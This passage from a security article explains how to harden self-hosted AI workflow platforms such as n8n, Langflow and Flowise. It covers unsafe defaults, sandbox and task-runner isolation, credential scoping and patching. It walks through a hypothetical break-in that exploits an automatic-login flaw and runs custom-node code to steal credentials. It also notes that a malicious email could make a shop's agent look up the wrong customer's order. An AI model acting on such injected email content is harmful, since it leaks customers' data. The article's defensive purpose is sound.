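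A good argument for this position is that only the operator knows who the users are and what the server can reach, and a programmer working alone on a laptop loses nothing by running their own code. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* gave operators similar advice about CVE-2026-25049, a bypass of n8n's expression filter. It recommended that those who couldn't patch immediately let only fully trusted people edit workflows and restrict the server's system privileges and network access.

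But many operators never change the defaults. Wiz's scan in February found that almost a tenth of public LiteLLM servers accepted the default master key. In October, the search engine ZoomEye counted 420,452 public n8n servers (Blanco, *420.452 instancias de n8n expuestas en internet*, 2026). A public server isn't necessarily vulnerable, but if 1% of those servers kept one dangerous default, about 4,200 would be open to attack.

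Even operators who followed the advice could remain exposed. Langflow's automatic login came with an administrator account that had a publicly known password. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, by Horizon3.ai, reports that Langflow was supposed to remove this account when an administrator turned automatic login off, but didn't if anyone had already used the feature. Horizon3.ai lists versions up to 1.10.1 as affected, although according to Langflow's *release notes*, the 1.10 series no longer accepts that password.

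The makers have since moved toward safer defaults. With version 2.0, in December 2025, n8n adopted the slogan "secure by default" for its self-hosted and cloud versions. The release turned off the node that runs operating system commands and stopped the Code node from reading environment variables. It also limited file access by nodes to one folder, according to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*. Langflow began requiring a password by default in version 1.13. For version 1.13.2, its developers document a new default that lets only administrators write custom code, which also applies to existing servers when they upgrade.

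Some unsafe defaults remain. Flowise's *Environment Variables* recommends network connections for Custom MCP in production, but the default is still stdio, which starts programs on the server. IBM warned about Langflow's lenient default for requests from other websites in its bulletin on CVE-2026-9103, and Langflow's documentation still lists that default.

A default can also sound safer than it is. n8n 2.0 runs the Code node in a task runner, a separate program that the announcement described as an isolated environment. By default, n8n starts this program on the same machine and under the same user account as itself. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this setup, known as internal mode, "insecure by design", because code that escapes the runner's sandbox can read everything n8n can. Version 3.0, in beta since 27 October 2026, deprecates internal mode but doesn't remove it. In *Preparing n8n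 for v3*, Münch (2026) expected the stable release in early December.

### Choosing from approved code

The shop's email flow needs no custom code, so the shop could give that ability up at little cost.

Langflow has a setting that turns off custom code, so that it never runs the code stored in a flow. It uses that code only to identify which node the user meant, then runs its own copy of the node. An administrator can review additional nodes and install them on the server. Langflow now applies this restriction to public flows by default, even where logged-in users may still write code.

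A fixed set of actions is only as safe as the actions in it. Flowise's short list of permitted commands for Custom MCP failed because those commands can run other programs. Obsidian Security suggests approving particular MCP packages instead, which would give an attacker far fewer options. Approved actions can still do harm. For example, a malicious email could cause a shop's agent to look up the wrong customer's order with a tool the shop had approved.

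### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Required login | Strangers using the editor | Stolen passwords, flaws that bypass the login, requests sent through an employee's browser |
| Private network access | Direct requests from the internet, even to an unpatched server | Intruders already inside, malicious emails that a flow fetches |
| Separate container for user code | Code reading the platform's files, memory and keys | Code that the platform runs elsewhere, escapes from the container |
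| Narrow credentials kept elsewhere | One break-in opening unrelated systems | Anything the flow itself may do |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Malware downloads, contact with command servers | Data returned in the reply to an attacker's own request |
| No custom code or local MCP programs | The ordinary ways to run code from the editor | Flaws in the restriction, misuse of approved nodes |

n8n's advisories give the clearest comparison of user code with and without separation. According to NVD, an escape from the Python sandbox, CVE-2026-27494, could give an attacker the whole n8n machine in internal mode. In external mode, where the task runner has its own container, the attacker might reach only other tasks on that runner. GitLab gives the same contrast for CVE-2026-27495. A third flaw exposed leftover data in memory, and external mode limited it to the runner's own memory, according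 to OSV's *CVE-2026-27496*. These are assessments of what could happen, not records of real attacks. Another task on the runner may also be handling customers' data at the time.

The container protects only against code that runs inside it. Task runners handle the Code node, so they would not have contained the many flaws in n8n's expressions. Langflow also has an optional sandbox, but it covers only Python interpreter nodes. Langflow runs the code of custom nodes in the server process before it uses the sandbox. An administrator who turned the sandbox on could easily believe it covered both kinds of node.

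Moving credentials off the server does not fully protect them either. Clark recommends a secrets manager, a separate service that stores passwords and gives them to authorized programs. Like encryption on the server, this helps against someone who steals only the database, but an intruder who controls the server can usually fetch the passwords just as the platform does. For example, Flowise can keep its encryption key in Amazon's secrets manager, but its settings include the Amazon credentials for retrieving the key. Flowise also tells administrators that they may reuse the Flowise password as the encryption key, which is poor advice because one leaked password would then also decrypt every stored credential.

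Limiting what each credential can access helps more. The shop could put a small service in front of its order database. The service would accept an order number and return only the parcel's status, so the workflow server would never hold the database password.

### Two break-ins at the shop

Suppose the shop put Langflow 1.10.0 on a public server and left automatic login on, the default setting. An attacker gets an administrator's token through the automatic-login flaw, CVE-2026-9103. The attacker adds a custom node, as any user might, and Langflow runs its code in the server process. The code reads the environment variables, the database and the encryption key, and sends the decrypted credentials to an outside address. The attacker can then log in to the mailbox and the order database, or search the internal network for other services, as JADEPUFFER did.

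Now suppose the shop runs the latest version, accessible only from the company network, with a login and no custom code. A firewall allows outgoing connections only to the mail service, the order service and the AI gateway. The mailbox token can read support mail and save drafts but can't send anything. The flow's only key to the gateway is a virtual one with a spending limit. The invoice flow runs on another server.

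An attacker who steals an employee's password and gets onto the company network can edit the email flow to read the inbox and look up orders, but they can't simply add a node that opens a shell. If they also know an unpatched flaw that lets them run code, they can take the stored credentials. Those credentials give access to very little, and the firewall still blocks connections to other destinations, because neither limit depends on Langflow.

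| What the attacker wants | Default settings | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Support inbox | All mail, and possibly the ability to send as the shop | All support mail, and the ability to save drafts |
| Order database | Everything its login can read or change | Parcel status, one order number at a time |
| Model provider | The real key, usable from anywhere | The gateway, up to the spending limit |
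| Invoice flow | Its accounting login | Nothing on this server |
| Internal network | Every service the server can reach | The order service and the gateway |

The inbox is exposed in both cases because the flow has to read it to work, so isolation can't hide the mail from the flow. The inbox also contains order numbers, which a patient attacker could use to look up many parcels. The shop could limit lookups per hour or delete old mail.

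### What the limits cost

In the n8n forum thread *Execute Command Node has removed*, a user asked for the command node back, calling it "really essential for advanced workflows", and another user replied with the setting that restores it. n8n's example of that setting enables every excluded node, so someone who wants one dangerous node back may well restore them all.

Langflow has a similar trap. An administrator who wants one custom node to work in a public flow may turn on the option that allows it. But that option makes every node in every public flow run its stored code, unless custom code is off for the whole server. Installing the one node on the server is safer but takes more work.

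Reviews also slow people down, because from Langflow 1.13.2 an administrator must review and install a custom node before ordinary users can run a flow that contains it. Langflow also won't run their older flows until someone updates the built-in nodes. In n8n, Python users need external mode, which means running and maintaining a second container. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0 cuts the default time limit for a Code node task from five minutes to one, so some long calculations will fail after an upgrade.

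Isolation can also break. In the forum post *PSA*, a user reported that external runners crashed at startup after n8n 2.8.0 came out in February 2026, so every Code node timed out. A fix in March repaired n8n's main image but not the one for the runners. The user said every installation with external runners was affected, which one user can't easily know. Still, a company whose order processing had stopped would have been tempted to switch back to internal mode.

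An administrator who forgets to select external mode may not notice, because the flows keep working and the main clue is a warning in n8n's startup log. External mode also requires matching versions of the two images, a shared secret and a network connection between the containers. n8n's *Harden task runners* adds further steps, such as an unprivileged user account, a read-only file system and a rule that stops code from reading the container's environment variables. The administrator should test the setup, for instance with a harmless flow that tries to read a dummy secret and contact a forbidden address.

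That test should also cover a firewall outside the platform. n8n 3.0 blocks flows from contacting more internal addresses than before, but only if an administrator has turned that protection on. Even then, code that has taken over n8n can bypass the block.

### Is a hosted service safer?

Flowise Cloud was not affected by CVE-2026-40933, the flaw in importing flows, because it had stdio turned off. Hosting helped because one company could turn off a dangerous feature for all its customers, while self-hosted users each had to change the setting themselves. In both cases, turning stdio off disables the MCP tools that have to run on the server.

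n8n's history is less reassuring, since the sandbox escapes that Cohen and Lahav described affected n8n Cloud too. On a shop's own server, such a flaw exposes the shop's credentials. On a shared service it may expose other companies' too, if the host hasn't separated its customers well.

A small company with no one to maintain a server is probably still better off with a hosted service, because the host can install a patch the same day, whereas a forgotten server may never get one. But customers usually can't inspect the host's isolation or add their own firewall, and a stolen editor password works just as well on a hosted account. The company would still need narrowly scoped credentials for its mailbox and order database.

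### Why patching still matters

Software enforces most of these limits, and that software has flaws too. IBM describes one in CVE-2026-9135, which let users run Python on Langflow servers whose administrators had forbidden custom code, so even correctly configured servers needed the patch.

Turning off a vulnerable feature can protect a server until a patch arrives. Flowise 3.1.3 blocked the environment variable that Obsidian had used to bypass the checks in 3.1.2, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-69263*. Administrators who had turned stdio off were already safe from that attack and, according to OSV, from CVE-2026-73601. Wiz warns that attackers often build exploits as soon as a fix appears in public code, sometimes before the flaw has a CVE number. Administrators who wait for monthly maintenance may therefore patch too late to prevent an attack.

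A patch does not invalidate stolen keys, so the owner still has to revoke them at the services that issued them. API keys that an intruder created inside Langflow also remain after an administrator turns off automatic login. Langflow has a script that re-encrypts stored credentials with a new key, which protects the database from someone who has only the old encryption key but does not help with a mailbox password that the intruder has already read.
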